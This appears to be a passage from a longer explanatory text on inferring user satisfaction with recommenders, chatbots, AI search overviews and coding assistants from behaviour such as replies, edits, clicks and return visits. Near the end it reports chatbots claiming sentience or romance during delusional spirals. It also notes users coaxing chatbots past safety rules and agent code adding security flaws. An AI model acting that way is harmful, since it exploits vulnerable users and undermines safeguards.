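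Satisfaction with a whole platform is harder to change. In 2018, Facebook redesigned its ranking around what it called meaningful social interactions. The number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5 per cent, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being. Ranking changes usually move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Because so few users answer surveys, a company that sees no change in satisfaction may have too few answers to detect one.

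### The case for trusting behaviour

There is also a serious argument for using engagement to infer what users want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in the journal version of the Twitter audit, note that economists often prefer revealed preferences because stated ones may not predict what people do. Respondents may also give the answer they think a researcher wants. It is easier to say "yes" to a documentary than to spend an evening watching it, so people who keep giving up their time for something presumably get something in return.

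Stated wishes can also be aspirational. One of the researchers behind *Recommendation and Temptation* ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, on DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that what people want on reflection should take priority over what they want in the moment, but it isn't obvious that it always should. Someone who watches cat videos after a hospital shift may be getting the rest they need, even if they call it wasted time the next morning.

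The audit's participants seem to have answered fairly candidly about political tweets, though their answers could still be wrong in other ways. If they had enjoyed the angry tweets but not liked to admit it, that could explain the audit's result for political tweets. But people who wanted to seem fair-minded should have turned down tweets that attacked their opponents, and the simulated timeline ranked by their answers kept about as much of that hostility as Twitter's ranking did. It mostly removed hostility towards their own side.

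The argument that people reveal their preferences by what they give up is also weaker for a feed than for a shop. Lingering on a tweet takes little effort and often no decision. Replying takes more effort, and the workshop's experts found that high-effort engagement tends to be better for retention. But in Epstein and colleagues' data, replies matched people's values less well than likes, which take a single tap. Effort shows that a post mattered to someone, possibly because it made them angry.

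Another defence is that people could switch the ranking off and mostly don't. Between 1 and 10 per cent of Twitter users opted out of the personalised timeline, but defaults alone can produce such figures. When Meta let people hide like counts on posts, 0.72 per cent did so. When it hid the counts by default, 35 per cent left them hidden, so neither figure shows a settled preference.

The defence is stronger on other points. Participants slightly preferred Twitter's selection of tweets in general, so engagement was at least a rough guide to their preferences for most of what they saw. A chronological feed has its own risks. When Facebook gave one to a group of users in 2020, the share of posts they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by 70 per cent, partly because the usual ranking also includes quality scores. The audit did not record which tweets participants clicked on or replied to. It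 compared their answers with Twitter's predictions of their behaviour, so part of the gap may come from poor predictions rather than from people acting against their own wishes.

A better test would have people use two feeds for several weeks each, one ranked by predicted engagement and the other by predicted survey answers, and then choose one for the next few months. Unlike with a survey answer, they would have to live with their choice, and they would not be making it while scrolling.

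## Judging chatbot answers from what the user writes next

People who dislike a chatbot's answer can leave, as they can with a search result or a video, but they can also write back and explain what was wrong. Suppose the person with the leaking tap asks a chatbot for help, and it advises replacing the rubber washer. The table lists six things the person might do next.

| Next message | Likely meaning | Another possibility |
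|---|---|---|
| "Thanks!" | The answer helped | The user is being polite and hasn't tried the repair yet |
| "It has a ceramic cartridge, not a washer" | The answer was wrong | The user is adding a detail they had left out |
| "How do I stop my tap dripping?" | The answer missed the point | The user wants a second version to compare |
| "What size washer do I need?" | The answer was good enough to build on | It left out something the user needed |
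| "Write a birthday message for my sister" | The user has finished with the tap | The user has given up on the tap |
| Nothing | The tap is fixed | The user has rung a plumber |

Rephrasing a request is much like reformulating a search, but thanks and corrections have no real equivalent in a search log. Even a blunt correction is an implicit signal, because the user mentions the ceramic cartridge to get a better answer and may not know that the company will use the message to judge the first answer.

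### From messages to a label

Companies cannot pay people to read millions of conversations, so they use a language model to sort them. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, describe how OpenAI does this for its chatbot:

1. Software picks a user's message at random from a conversation and removes personal details.
2. It adds the ten messages before it and the two after it, which would normally be the chatbot's answer and the user's reply. It cuts any message longer than 5,000 characters.
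3. A language model, GPT-5, looks in the user's reply for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction with the answer.
4. The model labels the interaction Good, Bad or Unknown.

The earlier messages provide context, since many messages mean little alone. The researchers give the example of "10 more", which makes sense only after a request for activities to do with teenagers. Including the whole conversation could also cause confusion. David Deming, one of the researchers, explains in his newsletter Forklightning that many people keep one ongoing conversation that jumps between topics.

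In the tap conversation, "Thanks!" would probably count as Good and the correction about the cartridge as Bad. The request for a birthday message doesn't show whether the user was satisfied with the plumbing advice, so the right label is Unknown.

Without that third label, the result would depend mostly on how the classifier handled unclear cases. Suppose that of 1,000 answers, 120 get a clearly positive reply, 40 get a clearly negative one, and 840 get a change of subject or no reply. Among the clear cases, good interactions outnumber bad ones by three to one. If the classifier counted every unclear case as Good, the ratio would be 24 to one. If it counted them all as Bad, bad interactions would outnumber good ones by about seven to one. Keeping the 840 separate also shows how little the company knows. Even if all 160 clear labels are right, the share of satisfied users could be anywhere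 from 12 to 96 per cent.

### ChatGPT's good and bad interactions

Chatterji and colleagues applied this method to one message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025. Good interactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. The ratio also varied by topic.

| Topic | Good interactions for each bad one | Good as a share of good and bad |
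|---|---|---|
| Self-expression, such as chat and role play | More than 7 | More than 87% |
| Technical help, such as programming | 2.7 | 73% |
| Multimedia, such as making images | 1.7 | 63% |

ChatGPT may have been better at conversation than at making images. But people also have different reasons to reply in the two tasks. Someone who is chatting will naturally respond to a remark they like, while someone who gets the image they wanted can save it and leave.

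In an invented example, ChatGPT satisfies 800 of 1,000 users in each of these two groups, and 15 per cent of dissatisfied users complain, which gives 30 bad interactions per group. If 25 per cent of the satisfied chatters write something warm, they produce 200 good interactions, and the ratio of good to bad is 6.7. If only 6 per cent of the satisfied image-makers do, they produce 48, and the ratio is 1.6. Differences in how often people express satisfaction could therefore produce a gap as large as the real one, even if both groups were equally satisfied.

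The rise over time is also hard to interpret. OpenAI improved its models during the period, but users may also have become more inclined to say thanks. The mix of topics changed too, with partly offsetting effects. Between July 2024 and July 2025, technical help, which has a low ratio, fell from 12 to about 5 per cent of messages, which would raise the overall ratio. Multimedia, which has an even lower ratio, grew from 2 to just over 7 per cent, which would reduce it.

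OpenAI published the instructions for its other classifiers but not for this one, so outsiders can't tell whether a question such as "What size washer do I need?" would count as Good, Bad or Unknown. The sample also leaves out conversations that users deleted, and users may delete some kinds more often than others.

### Whether two people would choose the same label

The researchers checked their classifiers against human judgements of conversations from WildChat, a public collection that users had agreed to share. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on the study, reports that this check covered only 149 conversations and that the labellers hardly agreed about interaction quality. Their kappa was 0.13, compared with 0.46 for conversation topic.

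Kappa measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose two people each label 70 per cent of interactions Unknown, 20 per cent Good and 10 per cent Bad. If they chose at random in those proportions, they would agree in 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54 per cent of cases. If they actually agree in 60 per cent, kappa is (0.60 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54), or 0.13. Kappa is low because both people use Unknown so often that chance alone would produce most of their agreement.

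Human labels that agree this poorly are a weak standard for judging a classifier. Chatterji and colleagues also compared the classifier with users' own thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which reflect satisfaction more directly but cover only the people who press the buttons. In both the ratings and the classifier's labels, requests for information or advice did better than requests to produce something, such as an email or computer code.

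Labellers can agree much more closely when they have detailed rules. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied WildChat and LMSYS, a collection from a website where people compare chatbots. They used a scheme in which a user's message can be positive feedback, no feedback, or one of four kinds of negative feedback:

- The user rephrases the request.
- The user points out a mistake without correcting it.
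- The user points out a mistake and corrects it.
- The user asks for information that the answer left out.

Two of the researchers each labelled about 54 conversations. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.74 for positive, negative or no feedback, and 0.60 for all six categories. They may have agreed this well partly because they were judging what a message did, which is easier to see than how satisfied its writer was.

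The labels could still be wrong despite the close agreement. This scheme would count the question about the washer size as negative feedback because the answer left the size out, but the user might have been pleased with the answer and ready for the next step. The broad definition may help explain why the researchers found so much negative feedback and so little praise. In WildChat, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback of some kind, as did 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onwards.

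OpenAI's classifier, in contrast, labelled several interactions good for every one it labelled bad. The models in the older collections were weaker, and their users differed from ChatGPT's, so some of the gap may be real. But the two methods may also give opposite labels to similar messages, so it is unsafe to compare one company's ratio with another's.

Automatic labelling added further errors. Liu and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o-mini to find feedback in whole conversations. It found only 36 per cent of the messages that the researchers had labelled as containing feedback, and 61 per cent of the messages it picked out had that label.

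### Rules learned from thumbs

Microsoft's researchers tried to learn the rules from users' ratings instead of writing them in advance. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, started with about 400 conversations with the company's chatbot Bing Copilot that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Their method has three steps:

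1. The language model GPT-4 reads each conversation, along with its rating, and gives up to three ways in which the user showed satisfaction or dissatisfaction.
2. GPT-4 condenses these reasons, one batch at a time, into a list of ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction. The researchers call each list a rubric.
3. For a new conversation, GPT-4 gives each sign 0 if it is absent, or a score from 1 to 10 for how much it is likely to affect the user's satisfaction. The overall score is the total for satisfaction minus the total for dissatisfaction.

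If the tap user says thanks (8), asks a follow-up question (3) and points out an error (6), the overall score is 8 + 3 − 6 = 5. An analyst can see which signs produced this score, whereas many other classifiers give only a number.

For Bing Copilot, the signs of satisfaction included gratitude, follow-up questions and new requests, and the signs of dissatisfaction included repetition, errors and sudden endings. Each of the 20 signs was significantly related to users' thumbs ratings. Follow-up questions were associated with satisfaction, although Liu and colleagues' scheme treats a request for missing information as negative. Both can be right, because a user may ask a follow-up question out of curiosity or because the answer was incomplete.

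On new conversations, the method predicted the thumbs ratings with an F1 score of 75.4 out of 100, averaged across satisfied and dissatisfied conversations and weighted by how common each was. GPT-4 scored 68.3 when the researchers simply asked it to rate satisfaction. A conventional statistical model trained on the same small sample scored 73.3, only 2.1 points below the method, so much of the method's benefit was that people could read its rules. All three scores cover only conversations that users had chosen to rate.

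Rules from Bing Copilot worked less well on a booking assistant. Eight of the ten signs of dissatisfaction with the booking assistant, such as a failed booking or a user having to accept a second choice, were not in the Bing Copilot rules. Replacing those rules with ones learned from the assistant's own conversations improved the F1 score by 20.8 per cent.

GPT-4 was too expensive to run on billions of conversations, so the researchers trained cheaper software to copy two of its judgements, about gratitude and negative feedback, and ran it on a week of live conversations. The users' messages contained relatively more negative feedback and less positive feedback than thumbs ratings did. A company that counted only thumbs would therefore get a more favourable measure of satisfaction than one based on what its users write.

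### A test against users' own labels

In an early experiment, the user's next message helped software detect satisfaction more when users had to write feedback on bad replies than when they did not. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022) reports that, for users who had to give feedback, software that saw only the conversation and the chatbot's reply was about 75 per cent accurate, averaged over satisfied and dissatisfied cases. Adding the next message raised this to about 95 per cent. For ordinary users, who did not have to give feedback, it raised the F1 score only from 65 to 71, although the software had not been trained on their conversations.

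Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) later ran a more demanding test in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, using conversations in which the users themselves had marked the ChatGPT answers that dissatisfied them. The researchers labelled a user message dissatisfied if it came straight after one of those answers. Their English data contained 107 conversations and 824 user messages, of which 147 (17.8 per cent) were labelled dissatisfied.

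The labels came from a survey in *Understanding Users’ Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024). Participants chose disappointing conversations from their previous 30 days, then marked and explained each bad answer. This meant outsiders didn't have to guess how users felt, but memory may have affected the ratings. The researchers paid participants £0.75 for each additional bad answer they reported from a conversation, which may have encouraged some to find more.

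The 2026 test measured average precision. The software ranks all the messages from most to least likely to show dissatisfaction. For each message that really does show it, the researchers calculate what share of the messages up to that point, including that one, show dissatisfaction. They then average those shares. If the only two such messages are second and fifth, the shares are 1 in 2 and 2 in 5, so the average precision is 45 per cent. A long list in random order would score about 17.8 per cent in this test, because that is the share of all the messages that show dissatisfaction.

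| What the software read | Small trained model | GPT-5.1 | Anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's answer | 32.0% | 20.3% | 26.2% |
| The user's next message | 33.1% | 25.9% | 20.0% |
| Both | 33.0% | 19.9% | 27.5% |
| The user's previous and next messages | 33.2% | 23.7% | 32.8% |

The best score, about 33 per cent, is nearly twice what chance would give. But on average, when the list reaches a dissatisfied message, about two in three of the messages flagged so far are false alarms. A company could not safely use such a list to decide which individual answers were bad.

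The small model scored only about one point lower when given the chatbot's answer than when given the user's reply to it. That difference is much smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so the reply added little or nothing for this model. The model had trained on about 60 per cent of the messages, some of them from the same conversations as the test messages, so it may have learned to recognise topics on which ChatGPT had disappointed people.

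GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model, had no such training. It did significantly better when given the user's message than when given the chatbot's answer, but it did worse with both than with the message alone. Saito and colleagues describe a programmer who pasted in a new piece of code after an answer about something else. GPT-5.1 judged the programmer dissatisfied only when it was also given the answer, perhaps because it mistook the change of subject for a complaint. A newer model might avoid such mistakes, but it would still have to infer feelings that some users never express.

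Kim's participants often did nothing about a bad answer. When they tried to fix the problem, it remained unresolved 72 per cent of the time. The most common complaint was that ChatGPT had misunderstood what they wanted, while inaccurate answers caused the most severe dissatisfaction. Neither a user's messages nor their own labels would reveal an inaccuracy they did not notice.

The test also gives little evidence about users who left, because a bad answer at the end of a conversation has no next message and so could not be among the 824. Participants had picked conversations that disappointed them, so the 17.8 per cent does not estimate how often ChatGPT's answers dissatisfied people in general.

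### The shape of the dialogue

Some measures use patterns across a dialogue rather than a verdict in one message. These patterns might include repeated requests, changes of subject, shorter messages or a sudden stop. They can reveal frustration in people who never complain, much as repeated queries can in search.

The anomaly detector in the 2026 test converted the text into a long list of numbers representing its meaning and style, then flagged cases that were unlike their neighbours. It scored 20.0 per cent when given only the user's latest message and 32.8 per cent when also given the user's previous message. The change between the two messages was evidently more informative than the latest message alone.

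One user asked ChatGPT for an Instagram profile text for a watch shop, then replied to its suggestion with the single word "SHORTER". Software can recognise that word as a complaint more easily when it also has the user's earlier request. The researchers compared two groups of dissatisfied messages. The detector caught the 30 in the first group more easily when it also had the user's previous message, and caught the 24 in the second in every condition that included the user's latest message. Messages in the first group averaged 10 words, compared with 28 in the second, and differed more in style from the user's previous message.

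But frustration does not always change how people write. Another user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, received them, and then asked for "5 more". The user had marked the ten new ideas as dissatisfying, although the request for more could look like enjoyment to an outsider. The anomaly detector missed the dissatisfaction because the two messages were almost identical.

In the researchers' Japanese data, one user told ChatGPT it was wrong about which television programme they meant, but had not marked its answer as dissatisfying. Correcting mistakes may be such an ordinary part of using a chatbot that some people don't mind it.

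The benefit of seeing the previous message also did not clearly carry over to Polish, Spanish or Japanese. With the same kind of detector, adding the chatbot's answer helped more than adding the previous message in all three languages. The samples were very small, with only six dissatisfied messages in Spanish, so the difference may be due to chance. Still, a measure developed on English conversations may not work equally well in other languages.

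### Learning from complaints

A complaint can describe what a better answer would contain, so developers might use it to improve a model as well as to measure satisfaction. Liu and colleagues tested whether this works. They concentrated on negative feedback, partly because users sometimes praised a chatbot for not refusing an improper request. In LMSYS, many users also used encouragement to get round the chatbot's safety rules. In both collections, requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than randomly chosen ones.

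The researchers took requests whose answers had drawn a complaint and used GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, to write new answers. It wrote one set from the original request alone and another from the request, the old answer and the complaint. The researchers then trained two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 new answers of each kind. For comparison, they trained the same models on new answers to randomly chosen requests, and also used a method that encouraged answers that had drawn praise and discouraged those that had drawn complaints.

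GPT-4 judged the models' answers to two sets of questions. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, each with a follow-up, that people wrote for the test. WildBench uses longer, more complex requests from real users. The table shows the scores after training on WildChat conversations. Higher is better, but the two tests use different scales.

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
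|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Encourage praised answers, discourage criticised ones | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that also used the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave both models their best scores on the short questions, but on the complex ones it did worse than using random requests and left Vicuna below its starting score. Training on LMSYS conversations gave similar results, except that Mistral did not benefit on the short questions either. Much of the improvement in the table therefore came from copying a stronger model, which needs no user feedback.

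Liu and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that training on past failures helps with easier tasks but not harder ones. The other is that complaints teach a model to guess at what the user has left unstated, which is a disadvantage when the instructions are already clear and detailed.

The tap conversation shows how the second could happen. The user asks how to stop a leak, gets advice about a washer, and replies that the tap has a ceramic cartridge. GPT-4o-mini writes a new answer about cartridges. The smaller model then learns to give that answer to the original question, which did not mention a cartridge. Guessing what the user left out may help with a short, vague question, but when a long request specifies everything, the model may add things nobody asked for or depart from the instructions.

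Two results fit this explanation better than the first. Training on answers to requests that had drawn complaints gave only slightly worse results on WildBench than training on answers to random requests, as long as GPT-4o-mini had not seen the complaint. Most of the drop came from using what the complaint said. Software that scores answers also compared the two kinds of new answer for LMSYS requests. It rated the one that used the complaint higher 48 per cent of the time when given the complaint, but only 19 per cent when given just the original request.

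A developer could test the explanation by keeping the first answer and the complaint in the training example. The model would then learn to discuss cartridges after a user mentions one, rather than in response to every question about a leaking tap.

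## Judging generated answers from clicks, edits, conversation length and return visits

A user who writes nothing after an answer may still open a link, scroll back, copy a paragraph or return later. A company can record these actions without interpreting anyone's words, and several resemble signals that search engines have used for years. AI overviews offer the most direct test of whether the old interpretations of these signals still work, because the generated answer appears on the same page as ordinary clickable results.

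### A long visit below a generated summary

A long visit to a result below an overview can count for or against the overview. Suppose the overview tells the person with the dripping tap to replace the rubber washer, and the person then spends 95 seconds on a page about ceramic cartridges. The page probably supplied something the overview left out. If the page instead compares new kitchen taps, the overview may have answered the question and made the person curious about replacing the tap.

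Wang and colleagues tested how well behaviour predicts how users rate an overview. Their larger dataset has 6,589 searches by about 5,400 users of a commercial search engine, which asked them to rate the overview from one to five in a box below it. The smaller has 554 searches by 31 people who carried out set tasks in a controlled study and rated the overview after each query. Both record how long the overview and the ordinary results were in view, which results people opened and for how long, and what they searched for next.

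The researchers' own method gives a language model the query, the overview, the user's actions and the text of the pages involved. The model first describes what each action suggests about the overview and labels it a good sign, a bad sign or neither, then predicts the rating. For the larger dataset, the researchers trained the model on 5,271 searches and tested it on the other 1,318. The smaller dataset had too few searches for training, so they used a larger model without training it.

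The table shows how closely each method's predictions correlated with users' ratings.

| Method | Larger dataset | Controlled study |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule about clicks and reformulations | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Fixed rule about dwell time | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Best judge that saw only the query and the overview | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Best conventional model trained on behaviour | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Language model that interpreted each act in context | 0.46 | 0.41 |

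The two rules did worse than a judge that ignored behaviour, even though the researchers also gave them a score for the quality of the overview's text. That score may have been weaker than the best judge's, but the rules' fixed interpretations of behaviour evidently did little to make up for it. Which rule did better also depended on the dataset, so neither is a safe choice. The conventional trained models also had the quality score, so their 0.41 does not come from behaviour alone.

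Behaviour did help when the model could interpret it. In a version without training, the correlation on the larger dataset was 0.41. It fell to 0.35 when the researchers withheld the user's behaviour and to 0.36 when they withheld the overview, so each contained information that the other lacked.

One user searched for "Conference poster layout", had the overview on screen for 42.6 seconds, and then searched for "Two-column poster, color scheme". The trained model treated the second query as a sign that the user had adopted the suggested layout, and the long viewing time as a sign that the overview was wordy. The user had indeed ticked "Too Verbose" as a reason for the rating, but not "Not What I Wanted". A rule that treats a reworded query as a failure would have counted the second query against the overview.

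In half of the test searches, however, the model's interpretations matched none of the reasons the user had given. Its predicted ratings were off by 1.1 points on average, and a correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about 21 per cent of the variation in ratings, too little to judge whether one person was satisfied. The ratings in the larger dataset come only from people who responded to the box.

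### Mouse and eye movements

People seldom click links in a chatbot's answer, so there may be no page visit to interpret. Researchers can instead look at how people read the answer. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026), workers on Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks chose topics they wanted to learn about and asked language models at least three questions on each. They saw either one answer or two answers from different models side by side. They rated every answer and, when shown two, said which they preferred. About ten times a second, the website recorded the position of the mouse and used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking. The researchers kept data from 59 workers.

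The researchers then tried to predict the preferred answer in 695 side-by-side comparisons. Software that used only the text of the question and answers was right about 55 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Adding mouse and eye movements raised accuracy to 64 per cent. Workers tended to spend longer on the answers they preferred and to read further into them. The mouse data was more useful than the webcam's eye data. Accuracy fell to 61 per cent without the mouse data and to 63 per cent without the eye data. The software relied more on eye movements for short answers, which people can read without touching the mouse, whereas they have to move it to scroll through long ones.

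The 64 per cent is probably somewhat too high. Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful measures using all the data, including the comparisons on which they later tested the software. When they included every measure, accuracy was 61 per cent. The workers also knew that they had to choose between the answers, which may have made them read more carefully than people usually do. In another test, workers saw one answer at a time, and the software predicted whether they preferred it to the previous one. It was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent from the text alone, but this test had only 248 comparisons.

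Chang and colleagues also used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models, and another model scored their output from 1 to 10. Training on predictions from the text alone raised the average score by 0.12 points. Predictions that also used mouse data raised it by 0.35. Adding eye movements produced the most accurate predictions but reduced the gain to 0.19. Training on the workers' stated preferences raised the score by only 0.11. However, the researchers used a different training method for the stated preferences, which could not give more weight to the clearest cases, so the results don't show that watching people works better than asking them.

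### Accepting and copying code

Programmers leave a more detailed record when they use assistants that suggest code as they type, because they can accept a suggestion with one key, then edit or delete it. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, studied GitHub Copilot, an early assistant made by their employer. They emailed a survey to 17,420 users and matched 2,047 responses to records of what those people had done. The survey contained twelve statements, such as "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot".

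The best predictor of a programmer's average answer was the acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that the programmer accepted. It correlated at 0.24 with perceived productivity, more strongly than any measure of whether the code was still there between 30 seconds and ten minutes later, but it accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation. Because the correlation compares people rather than suggestions, it may partly reflect that programmers who like the tool accept more suggestions and praise it more. In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025), the best single predictor was how many lines of suggested code people said they typically accepted at once, which also explained only a little of the variation.

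How productive people feel can differ from how productive they are. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. Some had no assistant, some had automatic suggestions and some had a chat window. The table compares three of the models, all now old.

| | CodeLlama-7b | CodeLlama-34b | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
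| Time per task, compared with no assistant | +10 seconds | −64 seconds | −78 seconds |
| Suggestions accepted | 9% | 5% | 15% |
| Chat answers from which people copied code | 29% | 27% | 35% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by programmers | 4.2 out of 10 | 3.3 out of 10 | 5.1 out of 10 |

Programmers accepted and copied least from CodeLlama-34b and gave it the lowest rating, yet they appeared to work much faster with it than with CodeLlama-7b. Acceptance and copying matched their opinions rather than their speed. Some of the differences could be due to chance, including the gap in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models and all the gaps in copying. Programmers may have rated CodeLlama-34b low because, as they complained, its suggestions ignored the surrounding code, and because its chat answers took about ten seconds to arrive, twice as long as the other models'.

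Mozannar and colleagues also checked whether accepted suggestions were still unchanged up to a minute later. Suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 survived more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, which fits the time savings. In the Copilot study, acceptance was a better predictor than survival, but the two results are compatible because that study asked people how productive they felt. Acceptance seems to be the better measure of satisfaction, while survival is closer to measuring usefulness.

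Users may also accept a suggestion before judging it, just as they click a result before reading it. Programmers sometimes accept a suggestion just to see it properly formatted, and then delete it. Copying is ambiguous too, since someone may copy an answer to use it, to check it elsewhere or to show a colleague what the chatbot got wrong. Not copying means little when the user only needs to read the answer, as the person with the dripping tap can do by following the instructions on the screen.

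A user who asks the chatbot to regenerate an answer may think the first one was bad or may want a choice. What they do next can help show which answer they preferred. Someone who regenerates a birthday message and copies the second version probably preferred it to the first, much as a click on result 3 suggests a preference over a skipped result 2. As with clicks, this preference doesn't show whether either version was good.

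### What people keep

More recent studies follow accepted code for longer. Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, tracked 5,831 accepted suggestions from 1,141 developers, who abandoned 31 per cent of them within 15 minutes. The developers usually kept a suggestion almost whole or deleted it completely, rather than put much work into repairing it. Judging an assistant by acceptances would therefore give it credit for a lot of code that people soon threw away. The share abandoned may differ for accepted suggestions in general, because the researchers looked for files likely to contain edits.

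An edit is less clearly a bad sign than a deletion. Liang and colleagues classified 56 per cent of the edited versions as changes to what the code did, 14 per cent as improvements in quality, such as fixing errors or adding comments, and 10 per cent as customisation, such as renaming a variable. Someone who replaces a sample name with their own is using the suggestion as intended, while someone who rewrites its logic may be correcting a mistake or building on a good start. Counting changed characters does not distinguish between these cases.

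How much AI output people keep also depends on what they are making. In *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026), writers kept 92.8 per cent of the characters that AI had added to their text, and deleted a slightly smaller share of the AI's characters than of their own. Programmers discarded 62 per cent of the suggestions they had accepted and 81 per cent of the passages they had copied from a chat. One possible reason is that faulty code often fails when someone runs it, while a weak paragraph produces no error message. But the two groups also differed in their tasks and in the length of the suggestions, and the researchers measured how much was kept differently for text and for code. The writers may have kept so much because the text was good or because they did not check it.

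The same question arises for coding agents, which edit files and run commands on their own. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to share their logs. Of the code agents wrote, 59.4 per cent ended up in a commit, a saved change to the project. The table separates sessions in which people and agents both wrote committed code from those in which agents wrote more than 99 per cent of it.

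| | Shared work | Almost all by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's code that reached a commit | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| Possible security flaws added per 1,000 lines | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The first row alone would suggest that agents do better work when people leave the coding to them, but the second row suggests the opposite. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher share could mean either that the code better fit what developers wanted or that developers scrutinized it less. The flaws, which the researchers counted with an automatic scanner, make less scrutiny hard to rule out. These developers were early adopters working on public projects, so the percentages may not hold for programmers in general.

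The survival of generated code over months is even harder to interpret. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed almost 650,000 lines of human and agent code that 215 open-source projects had accepted. Developers did not change agents' lines sooner than human lines, and when every accepted contribution counted equally, they changed agents' lines at a rate about 17 per cent lower. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) compared human and agent code in 44 ways. In 24 of them, code from assistants that worked under human supervision lasted significantly longer, mostly because of Copilot. The data on Devin, a more independent agent, were too sparse to detect any but very large differences.

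These results are good evidence against the idea that agents' code is disposable, but they cover only code that a project had already accepted. A line can also survive because nobody uses it or dares to change it. Survival is most informative soon after acceptance, while the programmer is still working on that part of the program and has a reason to fix what doesn't work.

### Returning within six hours

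Chatbot companies can also check whether a user comes back, even if the user never copies, edits or clicks anything. As with search sessions, though, people may return because the product helped or because their problem is still unsolved.

A worse chatbot could get more return visits. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot for help with a repair. Of those whose problem it solves, 20 per cent return within six hours with a new question, while 60 per cent of the others return to try again.

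| | Better chatbot | Worse chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 800 | 500 |
| Returns with a new question | 160 | 100 |
| Returns with the same problem | 120 | 300 |
| All returns | 280 | 400 |

Users of the worse chatbot might gradually stop using it over several months, as Bing's users did when its results got worse, but six hours is too short for that. A quick return is therefore more like a repeated query than a sign of loyalty.

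Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, describe how Meta has used quick returns to predict the results of A/B tests on an AI assistant:

1. The researchers trained a classifier on past conversations to predict whether the user would start a new session within six hours.
2. They had each new version of the assistant answer the same 4,832 prompts from past conversations, and the classifier scored its answers.
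3. They converted the difference from the current version's average score into a predicted change in engagement. This step also used a few other facts, including whether the new version came from a more or less capable tier of models.

They then made no further changes to the method and compared its predictions with the results of eight later A/B tests, which measured engagement over seven days and contained 113 comparisons between versions. The classifier's score alone predicted a significant change in the wrong direction 31 times. The full method never did, and its F1 score was 81 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for the classifier alone.

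All 31 errors came from the 35 comparisons between models of different tiers. Poor answers may have brought people back quickly to try again, so the classifier learned to favour them. It may also have been less accurate on answers unlike those it was trained on. The full method avoided these errors mainly because it was given the tiers. For the other 78 comparisons, where that information could not help, its F1 score was 67 per cent and the classifier's was 63, a difference that could be due to chance. Meta mostly needs comparisons of this second kind, since it uses the method to choose between versions of one model and between sets of instructions for it.

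Li and colleagues warn that a return within six hours does not show whether the person came back because the assistant was useful or because it wasn't. They add that engagement is not the same as users' welfare, and that the method should help decide which versions to test, not which to release. Since the A/B tests measured engagement too, even perfect predictions of their results would not show that users were satisfied.

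### Long conversations

Conversation length is as ambiguous as search session length. A long conversation can come from a difficult task or a run of bad answers, but it can also have a more harmful cause.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Some volunteered through a survey, some came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation, and journalists referred others. The researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so the study cannot show how common delusional conversations are. It also has no comparison group of people who used chatbots without harm.

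The logs contained 391,562 messages, most of them from conversations with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. A language model labelled each message for 28 features, such as whether the chatbot claimed to be conscious. On a sample of 560 messages, its labels matched the majority human label 78 per cent of the time. The researchers then counted how many messages followed each one in the conversation, adjusting for its position in the conversation.

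After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was, on average, more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient, the rest was more than 50 per cent longer. Moore and colleagues allow that such messages may keep people talking, or that people who were going to talk for a long time anyway may be more likely to reach these subjects.

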